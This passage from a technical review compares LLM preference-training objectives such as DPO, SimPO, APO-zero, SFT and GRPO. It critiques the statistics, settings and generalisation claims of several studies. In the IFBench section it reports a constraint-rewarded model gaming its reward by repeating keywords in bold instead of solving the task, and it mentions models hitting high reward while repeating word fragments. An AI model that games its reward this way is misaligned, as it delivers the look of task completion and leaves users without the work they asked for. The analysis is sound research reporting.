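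DPO's indifference to such shifts permits likelihood displacement, but on this account it also saves the model unnecessary work.

The account predicts a gap between pairwise and pointwise objectives only at intermediate difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity both to shift the scores and to rank the answers, and on a very hard task it can do neither. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with tiny neural networks of one to eight hidden units, which had to rank two numbers representing the quality of two answers. For half the prompts, they added 0.9 to both numbers, which left the correct order unchanged.

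Without this addition, all objectives ranked equally well. With it, the pointwise losses removed more of the bias than the pairwise ones, but networks with three hidden units ranked less accurately under them. The difference in accuracy disappeared in networks with more than four units. This makes sense because ranking requires only a score that rises with the number, while removing the bias also requires the network to identify which prompts received the extra 0.9.

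In a similar experiment in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, networks with three units ordered 89% of pairs correctly with pairwise training and 71% with pointwise training. With one unit, the figures were 44% and 42%. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the one-unit networks presumably gave both answers the same score. The one-unit networks are therefore a poor model of a 3-billion-parameter language model, which learns much from preference pairs.

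The evidence from real models is weaker. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average score varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training, as predicted, but results for the smaller model were mixed. This supports the claim that pointwise losses shift the scores, but it doesn't show that the shifting makes the answers worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues also did not measure difficulty separately. They call summarisation easy and chat hard for the 3-billion-parameter model because of the results they got, so hardly any pattern of gaps could contradict the theory.

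The theory also assumes that pairwise training uses the spare capacity to correct pairs in the wrong order. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* concludes that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. A pairwise loss could still correct more of these errors than a pointwise one, but the benefit of pairwise training may come from something else.

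### Consequences for anchored objectives

These experiments were a fair test of APO-zero, because UltraFeedback's preferred answers were probably better than the model's own. The Llama model scored only 10.3% on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training, and many of the preferred answers came from stronger chat models. APO-zero still scored 3.7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about 2 points below it in mathematics at both model sizes, but it beat the other pointwise objectives on Arena-Hard.

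The result weakens the case for APO-zero as a general replacement for DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had found that APO-zero outperformed DPO with β fixed at 0.1. But its lead was largest on preference pairs built from CLAIR's revised answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test such pairs, where keeping the preferred answer's probability high may matter more.

It is also unclear how strongly APO-zero anchored the answers at its best chat setting. With β = 0.003, an answer's log-probability must change by more than 300 before its implicit reward reaches 1. If the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 50 and the rejected one's by 150, APO-zero would push the preferred answer only about 5% harder than the rejected one, while DPO would push both equally. The first version of the paper proves that the gradients of objectives built on the same kind of score point in the same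 direction as β approaches zero.

APO-zero and DPO should therefore produce similar models at a small β unless the log-probabilities change a lot. DPO did best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but APO-zero did not improve at that rate with the same β. This suggests that the log-probabilities changed enough for the two losses to diverge, though differences between training runs may have contributed. The comparison does not show how APO-zero would perform in gentler training at a higher β, such as Hugging Face used for SmolLM3.

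APO-down was not among the eight objectives. Its loss combines a pointwise term with a pairwise one, so it does not fit fully in either group. It is meant for models that write better answers than the preferred ones, and none of the models here clearly did. Testing whether the choice between APO-zero and APO-down should depend on the quality of the preferred answers would require a tuned comparison that includes both objectives and a stronger starting model.

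## Twenty DPO variants and the effect of model size

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every objective before comparing it. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, instead ran twenty objectives with preset hyperparameters and repeated part of the comparison on models of four sizes. No variant reliably beat DPO. Model size seemed to matter more, since SFT beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but fell behind it at 7 billion. The small number of runs partly explains why no variant stood out, and the way the test extracts answers partly explains the apparent effect of model size.

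### Twenty objectives with five seeds each

Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K problems for three epochs. The study took about 240 runs and cost roughly $700 in computing time. A hundred of the runs compared DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five random seeds for each objective. A seed fixes the random elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples.

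The table gives GSM8K accuracy for nine of the twenty variants. The p-value is the probability of a difference from DPO at least as large as the one observed if the two objectives were equally good.

| Objective | Mean | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
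| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| APO | 48.1 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, and estimates that the choice of loss function matters by about one point, far less than model size.

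The correction protects against false discoveries, but it makes real differences harder to find. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. The scores contradict this. If each run varies by $s$ = 2.27 points, as DPO's did, the difference between two averages of $n$ = 5 runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.27\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 1.4$$

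An objective would have to be nearly 8 points better than DPO to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, and about 4.6 points better to have the same chance of passing the uncorrected one. Detecting a one-point difference with the same probability would take about 80 seeds per objective without the correction and about 150 with it.

A non-significant difference from DPO therefore does not show that a variant performs equally well. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points for ORPO's advantage over DPO. For APO, the interval runs from 5 points worse than DPO to 2 points better.

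The objectives do seem to differ. Even without the two worst, SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the other 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, whereas variation between seeds alone would produce about 1.1. The experiment is good evidence that no variant is a dramatic improvement at these settings, but it only weakly supports the claim that the choice of loss changes the average score by only a point.

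Li found no pattern when grouping the variants by type of divergence, weighting scheme or robustness to noise. Grouping them by how they treat the preferred answer might be more informative. DPOP and the original ORPO, which both help keep that answer's likelihood high, scored higher than DPO, and SFT scored 54.4% in a separate set of runs. This would fit the idea that likelihood displacement does more harm in mathematics than in chat, but nobody planned the comparison in advance and the pattern could be due to chance.

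APO's average of 48.1% is weak evidence about anchoring. The documentation of oxRL, the software library that Li wrote for these experiments, describes its APO only as anchored to the reference "with adaptive margin" and doesn't identify it as APO-zero or APO-down. Those two variants have opposite effects on the preferred answer, so the result isn't evidence for or against either.

### Settings that did not suit SimPO

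Li used preset values for each method because most developers do the same. But the study's settings table lists γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 for SimPO, and 0.1 is a usual β for DPO. Meng and colleagues searched β values between 2.0 and 2.5 when they introduced SimPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* searched between 0.3 and 3.0, and *RePO* (2025) found that SimPO's results on AlpacaEval 2 kept improving as β rose from 1 to 10.

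SimPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\,\Delta)$, where Δ is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. With γ = 0.5, the weight is 0.62 at Δ = 0 for any β. At Δ = 1, it is 0.18 with β = 2 but 0.60 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the weight doesn't fall to one half until Δ = 5, when the typical token of the preferred answer is about 150 times as likely as that of the rejected one.

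So at Li's setting, SimPO updated the model almost as strongly on pairs it already ordered correctly as on pairs it ordered wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues had seen a summarisation model collapse under a loss that never weakened its updates on correctly ordered pairs. The 11.5-point deficit may therefore be due more to a β borrowed from DPO than to any defect in SimPO.

Using a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every objective raises a similar doubt. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between methods and that the choice strongly affects the scores. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), the rates chosen for four related objectives differed by up to a factor of ten on one OLMo model. Gorbatovski and colleagues saw apparent weaknesses disappear with tuning. Li argues that tuning alone is unlikely to change the overall conclusion. This is reasonable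 for the claim that no variant is far better than DPO, but less so for a ranking of the variants.

Li also describes Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45. But the loss starts at 50.7 when β is 0.1 in the form Gorbatovski and colleagues used, so ending in that range may mean that training was working.

### A fault in the random seeds

In the first version of the runs, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with each of several seeds. Li traced this to the component that shuffles the training data, which uses a seed of zero unless the program passes it another. Li's program didn't pass one, so every run saw the examples in the same order. All runs also started from the same released weights, so they made identical updates and produced identical models.

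After correcting the program, Li retrained five methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds each.

| Method | First result | Mean after the correction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 54.4 | 53.9–55.2 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.0–52.5 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 48.9–53.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.1 | 48.2–49.6 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 38.7 | 36.9–41.1 |

The ranking stayed the same, and the worst SFT run beat the best DPO run by more than four points. But the first results for DPO and SimPO were higher than any of their corrected runs, so results from a single data order can be misleading. On the 3-billion-parameter model, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

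It is unclear how far the fault affected the comparison of twenty variants. Li reports that 12 of them each ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests that the old fault affected them. Yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds, and identical models should score the same when the test always takes the most likely token. If some of that variation came from evaluation instead of training, the standard deviations do not measure what the significance tests assume they measure.

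The 7-billion-parameter models had two seeds per method, but Li repeated only the two middle sizes after finding the fault. The 7-billion-parameter scores are therefore best read as one run each.

### The reversal with size

The next table gives the scores that led Li to conclude that the ranking reverses. For three of the sizes, the "Before" scores were calculated by subtracting the reported gains.

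| Model size (parameters) | Before | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | – |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT led DPO by 5 points and SimPO by 16. At 7 billion, SFT came last, 7 points behind DPO and 9 behind SimPO. The best result at 1.5 billion parameters was 58.0%, from a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, that sampled four solutions per problem and used about 12 times as much GPU time as SFT. On the smallest model it scored 32.5%, slightly below SFT, and Li suggests that a model this weak finds too few correct solutions to learn from. The details of the reinforcement learning loss made more difference than those of the preference losses. A version that weighted whole answers instead of tokens scored 39.6%,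 and another, which became numerically unstable, scored 5.2%.

The 3-billion-parameter row looks wrong at first sight. Before training, that model scored a third as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as better at mathematics than two larger rivals, Phi-3.5-mini and MiniCPM3-4B. Geng and colleagues had also found it more than 11 points better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Both models scored higher in their tests than any model of the same size did in Li's tests, even after training.

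### How the test finds the answer

Most of this discrepancy comes from format. Every reference solution in GSM8K ends with four hash signs and the final number, according to the documentation of OxiBonsai, an evaluation tool. Strict scoring accepts a model's answer only if it appears in this form, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the reply. The training library XTuner defines the two methods this way, and Li reports scores for both. The tables so far show strict scores.

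| Model | Training | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | None | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7 billion | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| | KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| | IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SFT raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 7 points under strict scoring but lowered it by almost 19 points under flexible scoring. The preference objectives lowered the flexible score even more. A developer who looked only at the strict score would have missed that the model had become worse at arithmetic, or at least at finishing with the right number.

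At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first under strict scoring but fourth under flexible scoring. Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to its learning the format unusually well, perhaps because no reference model constrains it. The gap may also arise because the model sometimes gives the correct marked answer and then keeps writing until it produces another number, which can make a reply pass the strict test but fail the flexible one. This probably happened on about 5% of the problems or more.

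A reply that passes either test almost certainly contains the right result, so the higher of the two scores is a fairer lower bound on what each model solved. By this measure, SFT solved at least 80.3% of the problems, DPO 85.0% and SimPO 85.8%. SimPO's lead over DPO is smaller than the sampling error of about one point. SFT is still behind, but by about 5 points instead of 7 to 9. Format therefore explains part of the reversal and perhaps all of SimPO's lead.

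### What else changed at 7 billion parameters

Li trained every parameter of the smaller models but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the largest. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The constant α scales the correction. If $W_0$ is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, it contains 16 million numbers. With rank $r$ = 16, as in Li's runs, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 128,000 numbers. This saves a great deal of memory but restricts how the model can change.

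LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full training. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) used a rate four times as high for LoRA as for full training, and LoRA still scored about 3 points lower on their classification task. Li's settings table lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every run. SFT may therefore have gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters because the model barely learnt from the solutions, and the low rate may have suited the preference objectives, especially SimPO.

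Li tested whether LoRA caused the reversal by trying it on the 3-billion-parameter model, and concluded that size was the cause. But Li did not train every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model, which would have separated the two explanations. The reversal coincides with the switch to LoRA, since SFT was still ahead of DPO at 3 billion parameters. Training times also suggest that something besides size changed between the models. The 3-billion-parameter SFT runs took 12 minutes, less than the 14 minutes for the model half as large, while the 7-billion-parameter runs took five and a half hours.

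The preference methods also learnt from synthetic pairs, while SFT learnt from different data. Unlike the controls by Geng and colleagues, the comparison therefore does not isolate the value of the rejected answer. All the models trained on one narrow task, and the methods differed far more on that task than on tests from outside it.

Demonstration quality is still a plausible reason for the reversal, since Geng and colleagues found that SFT needs better demonstrations than DPO does. GSM8K's short reference solutions might well have helped a model that scored 31% but offered little to one that scored 76%. If so, the level at which SFT falls behind depends as much on the quality of the demonstrations as on the number of parameters.

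### Seventeen algorithms on summaries and dialogue

Much larger searches exist for tasks without a correct answer. For *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did more than 3,500 training runs at Google on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They count seventeen algorithms, though their results list eighteen. For each one they tried three learning rates, three KL penalty strengths and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering people helpfully and harmlessly.

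They then compared each algorithm's best model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table gives win rates according to the larger of their two judges, a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

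REINFORCE is the simplest reinforcement learning method in the table. It makes a sampled answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline, the reward one would normally expect, and less likely if it is below. It matched DPO on both tasks, while PPO was about 10 points behind. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a sampling error of over 3 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. The results separate a stronger group of methods from a weaker one, but are too noisy to rank the methods within the stronger group.

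They collected new preferences during DPO training, so its near-tie with GRPO agrees with what Lanchantin and colleagues found for online DPO but is not evidence about DPO on fixed pairs. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT and the offline variants. In its online DPO, the current model generated two answers at a time and a reward model ranked them. This also reduced the model's tendency to write without stopping.

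In best-of-N cloning, the method here that bears on imitation, the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to reproduce it. This is SFT on the model's own selected answers. It matched DPO on summaries but scored 11 points lower on dialogue. Spangher and colleagues place it among the best methods overall, which its dialogue score hardly supports. They did not test reasoning, and some of their models reached high rewards while repeating a fragment of a word.

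### When the two losses nearly coincide

Feng and Yang used a much smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The model's main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They turned each of 283,011 training examples into a preference pair, with the correct label preferred and the wrong one rejected.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
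| SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

Each figure is the best checkpoint of a single run, so Feng and Yang rightly treat the differences as descriptive. They explain the near-tie by the similarity between the preference pairs and the SFT labels. The similarity goes further than that. Their version of DPO has no reference model, and the classifier chooses between only two labels. If $z$ is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, the losses are

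$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

With β = 1, the SFT and DPO losses would be identical. With β = 0.2, which Feng and Yang used, DPO's gradient shrinks less on examples that the model already gets right. At $z$ = 2, SFT's weight has fallen to 0.12 and DPO's, before multiplying by β, to 0.40. Otherwise, both losses push the model in the same direction, because with only two labels, making one more likely always makes the other less likely. The experiment therefore cannot show whether contrast helps when a model writes free text.

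Their second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, did involve free text. In each pair, Shakespeare's continuation was the preferred one and the model's own was the rejected one. DPO improved a measure of textual overlap by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and 0.28 with 65, about as much as the score varied between sampling seeds. With 325 pairs made from the same 65 poems, the best checkpoint was the one from before DPO started. A model can learn little from so few poems, whichever loss is used.

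Imitation works best in these studies when the demonstration already contains most of what the rejected answer could add. A correct two-way label contains all of it, because it rules out the only alternative. Worked solutions can be nearly as informative for a small model that solves few problems and hasn't yet learned the expected format. Training on the model's best summary also uses a comparison to select that summary, although the SFT loss doesn't include the rejected ones. For a developer with a weak model and good solutions, SFT is a sensible first choice that takes little compute.

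## How far the gains carry to new domains and new instructions

Most scores so far measure how a model does on new prompts of the kind it was trained on, such as unseen GSM8K problems after training on other GSM8K problems. Developers usually hope for broader gains. They may want the gains to carry over to a new domain, where the task is the same but the material differs, as when a model trained to summarise Reddit posts has to summarise news. Or they may want gains in an ability the model wasn't trained on, such as better science answers after training on arithmetic.

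### From Reddit to news, cooking and other harmful requests

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B in one domain (the source) and tested them in another (the target). They did this for three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts, then news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail
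- answering questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum, then from AskCulinary
- responding safely to requests about cybercrime, then about violence and physical harm

One study compared SFT with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. For summarisation and question answering, GPT-5-nano judged each answer against one written by a person. For safety, the researchers measured the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

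The table gives Llama's win rates on summaries after training on Reddit data alone.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline objectives such as DPO specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. The gaps between Reddit and news scores support this conclusion, but the news scores alone give it little support, because DPO, PPO and GRPO all ended between 58% and 60%. DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit posts, and PPO's is negative because it did worse on them than SFT. The untrained model already had a gap of 29 points. DPO improved on that model by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly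 all of the improvement carried over. ORPO is a better example of poor transfer, since it did no better on news than SFT.

The pattern also depends on the model. On Olmo, DPO trained only on Reddit data had a gap of −1.0 points, and GRPO had a gap of 8.3 points.

A small gap between domains can be just as misleading. On question answering, Llama won 54.6% of comparisons in engineering and 61.4% in cooking before training. After SFT and DPO on engineering questions, it won 60.7% and 61.5%. Karouzos and colleagues describe this task as largely unaffected by the change of domain, but training added about six points in engineering and only 0.1 in cooking. When they told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong community's style, the cooking score dropped to 57.6%. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model wrote mostly about dripping fat, smoke and oven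 fires.

Safety gains carried over well in some runs and hardly at all in others. GRPO on cybercrime data raised Llama's safety score for violent requests only from 32.9% to 39.5%. KTO, applied to the base Olmo model without SFT, raised the score from 35.9% to 74.5% for cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% for violence. These scores depend only on whether replies are flagged, so a model could reach 100% by refusing everything or writing nonsense.

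The experiments don't cover mathematics, code or checkable instructions, and each task has only one direction of transfer. They also don't include APO-zero, so Hugging Face's tests of SmolLM3 remain the more relevant evidence on how well APO-zero's gains carry over.

### Target-domain data and the loss of variety

The simplest remedy is to include some target-domain text in SFT. Another is pseudo-labelling, in which a larger teacher model answers prompts from the target domain. Its answer becomes the preferred one and the dataset's original answer the rejected one, so no person has to judge target-domain pairs.

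The next table shows Llama's win rates on news. In the first three rows, DPO used the Reddit preference pairs, regardless of the SFT data. In the last two rows, SFT and DPO both used the teacher's summaries.

| Training data | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit for SFT | 36.1 | 58.1 |
| Reddit and news for SFT | 57.3 | 68.5 |
| News for SFT | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 44.2 | 62.9 |
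| Teacher's summaries of news | 83.4 | 78.5 |

Replacing the original data with the teacher's Reddit summaries raised DPO's news score by about 5 points. Using the teacher's news summaries instead added another 16, so the domain mattered more than the quality of the writing. A tenth of those news summaries was enough for SFT to score 83.7% and DPO 77.1%.

Imitation worked better than contrast on these summaries, much as it did on the Stronger Preferred dataset, possibly again because the two texts in each pair differed in style. DPO did more damage in the safety experiment with Olmo. SFT on the teacher's answers had brought the safety score for violent requests to 95.6%, and DPO on the teacher's pairs then cut it to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

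Pseudo-labelling made the summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much their meanings differed, on a scale where zero means no difference. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With the teacher's data, the offline objectives scored only 0.07 to 0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25.

Some of the loss came from the pseudo-labelled model copying the teacher's habits. About 10% of its summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's followed a fixed pattern, starting with "The article discusses" and moving on to what "the author" argues or advises, compared with about 0.2% of summaries written by people. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect this repetition. It may not matter to someone who wants a single reliable summary, but it would matter in a tool for creative writing.

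### The implicit reward on unfamiliar answers

A DPO-trained model can also use its implicit reward to rank answers it did not write. If training has taught the model something general about quality, its rankings should remain accurate on unfamiliar answers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

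A separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, by 3% on average and at most 7%. The difference affected later training. A DPO model that scored 10.1% on AlpacaEval rose to 13.9% after two more rounds of DPO when the separate model labelled the new pairs, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward labelled them.

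Results were more mixed in a later test. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
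| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The implicit reward was worse than a separate reward model at judging familiar content in new words, but better in new domains. Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for the weakness with new wording. A separate reward model calculates its score from the hidden state at the end of an answer. Training that raises the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar hidden states, which often have similar meanings. The implicit reward depends instead on the probabilities of particular tokens, which compete with one another. If training makes "Yes" more likely, "Certainly" can become less likely in the same place, even though it means the same thing.

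In one extreme case, the preferred answers were four sentences expressing agreement and the rejected answers were four expressing disagreement. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both learnt to rank these sentences perfectly. On reworded versions, the separate model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right in only about 2% of cases, which means it ranked nearly all the new sentences backwards. The advantage in mathematics and code remains unexplained. It did not reappear in the opposite direction, as both rewards were close to guessing on chat and code after training on mathematics.

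A DPO model can learn to recognise good answers without being able to write them. This counts against another explanation for the weakness, that the model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The trained model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but could not generate a valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, so a correct route can become a thousand times more likely and still have almost no chance of being generated.

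Both kinds of reward do poorly when the preferences themselves change. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each call for one of four answers in different styles, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Tülu 3's separate reward model picked the right answer from a pair 62.7% of the time, and the implicit reward of its DPO model did so 55.4% of the time. When choosing among all four answers, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

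Some remedies for likelihood displacement may make the implicit reward less accurate. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* measured the reward's accuracy on UltraFeedback and on two datasets absent from training, and found that accuracy dropped more for DPOP and for DPO with an SFT term than for the other objectives.

However, a model that ranks answers accurately does not always write good ones. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) measured both abilities on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO moved the model further from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate of its own answers peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward, the reward and the win rate rose together. DPO had the higher win rate while both models were still close to the reference. A developer who uses held-out accuracy to decide when to stop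 DPO could therefore train for too long, even if the prompts are similar to those used in training.

### Constraints that the model has not seen

Many developers train on constraints like the 25 in IFEval, so *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which attaches 58 new constraints to 300 user requests withheld from public datasets. The new constraints involve more counting, copying and manipulation of words than IFEval's. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question.

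They tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each of its stages, and after GRPO training that rewarded it for following constraints.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RLVR (released model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After DPO, then GRPO on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Every version scored about 50 points lower on IFBench. Even stronger models of the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on IFEval's constraints. Overfitting is probably part of the cause, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so a model could score lower without having overfitted.

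Tülu 3's ordinary DPO stage added 8.3 points on IFEval and 4.8 on IFBench, so some of the IFEval improvement may have carried over. GRPO on constraints added another 19.1 points on IFBench, although its training set used IFEval's 25 constraints and 29 new ones, none of which are in IFBench. This is strong evidence that training on one set of constraints can help with others.

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO by training with each method on the same constrained prompts. For DPO, five other models wrote the answers. A preferred answer met every constraint in its prompt, and a rejected answer broke at least one.

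| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on the familiar constraints but by 1 to 3 on the new ones in IFBench. With 300 prompts, each IFBench score has a sampling error of about 2.6 points, so this smaller lead could be due to chance. GRPO starting from the same DPO model scored 44.6 on IFBench in the final recipe but only 30.6 in this comparison. The training data and settings therefore affected IFBench scores more than the choice between DPO and GRPO did.

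The comparison also favours GRPO for reasons unrelated to its loss. GRPO learnt from the model's own fresh answers, while the DPO pairs came from other models. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained DPO online, so that it also learnt from fresh answers, it matched GRPO in mathematics. The DPO pairs also included few difficult prompts, because a prompt was used only if at least one of the five models met every constraint. Of the prompts that models answered perfectly, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five.

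Variety in the training constraints improved transfer. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. Performance could drop when only the numbers in a constraint changed. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on a test with limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked at least as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

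*VerIF* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on five broad types of constraint, such as length and keywords, improved performance on most of the constraint types in IFEval, including some that the training had not covered.

Reasoning before answering may also help. Pyatkin and colleagues ran GRPO on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with a prompt format that encouraged reasoning, and the model scored 53.7 on IFBench. The instruction-tuned version scored 45.9 after GRPO, although it was slightly ahead on IFEval. The two runs differed in starting model as well as prompt format, so the reasoning format may not explain the whole gap on IFBench.

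The model that followed constraints best was worse as a general assistant. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points because the reward checked only the constraints. In one case, the user set a mathematical problem about a flower shop and asked for certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text, and the model just repeated the keywords in bold. Adding a reward model's score to the constraint check brought AlpacaEval 2 back to 31.6, but IFBench dropped to 30. Pyatkin and colleagues describe instruction following as "slightly lower" with the combined reward. That fits the IFEval score of 86.1, but on IFBench, which tests new constraints, most of the gain was lost.

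### From GSM8K to other tests

Xiaoyi Li's 240-run study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models only on GSM8K problems, then tested some of them on MATH and on three general tests. The general tests cover science questions (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande). The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the general test scores averaged.

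| Training on GSM8K | GSM8K | MATH | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | – | 59.3 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 59.2 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 59.4 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 59.0 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 | 59.5 |

The trained models were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but only 0.54 points apart on MATH and 0.47 on the general tests. At 7 billion parameters, the spread was 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general tests.

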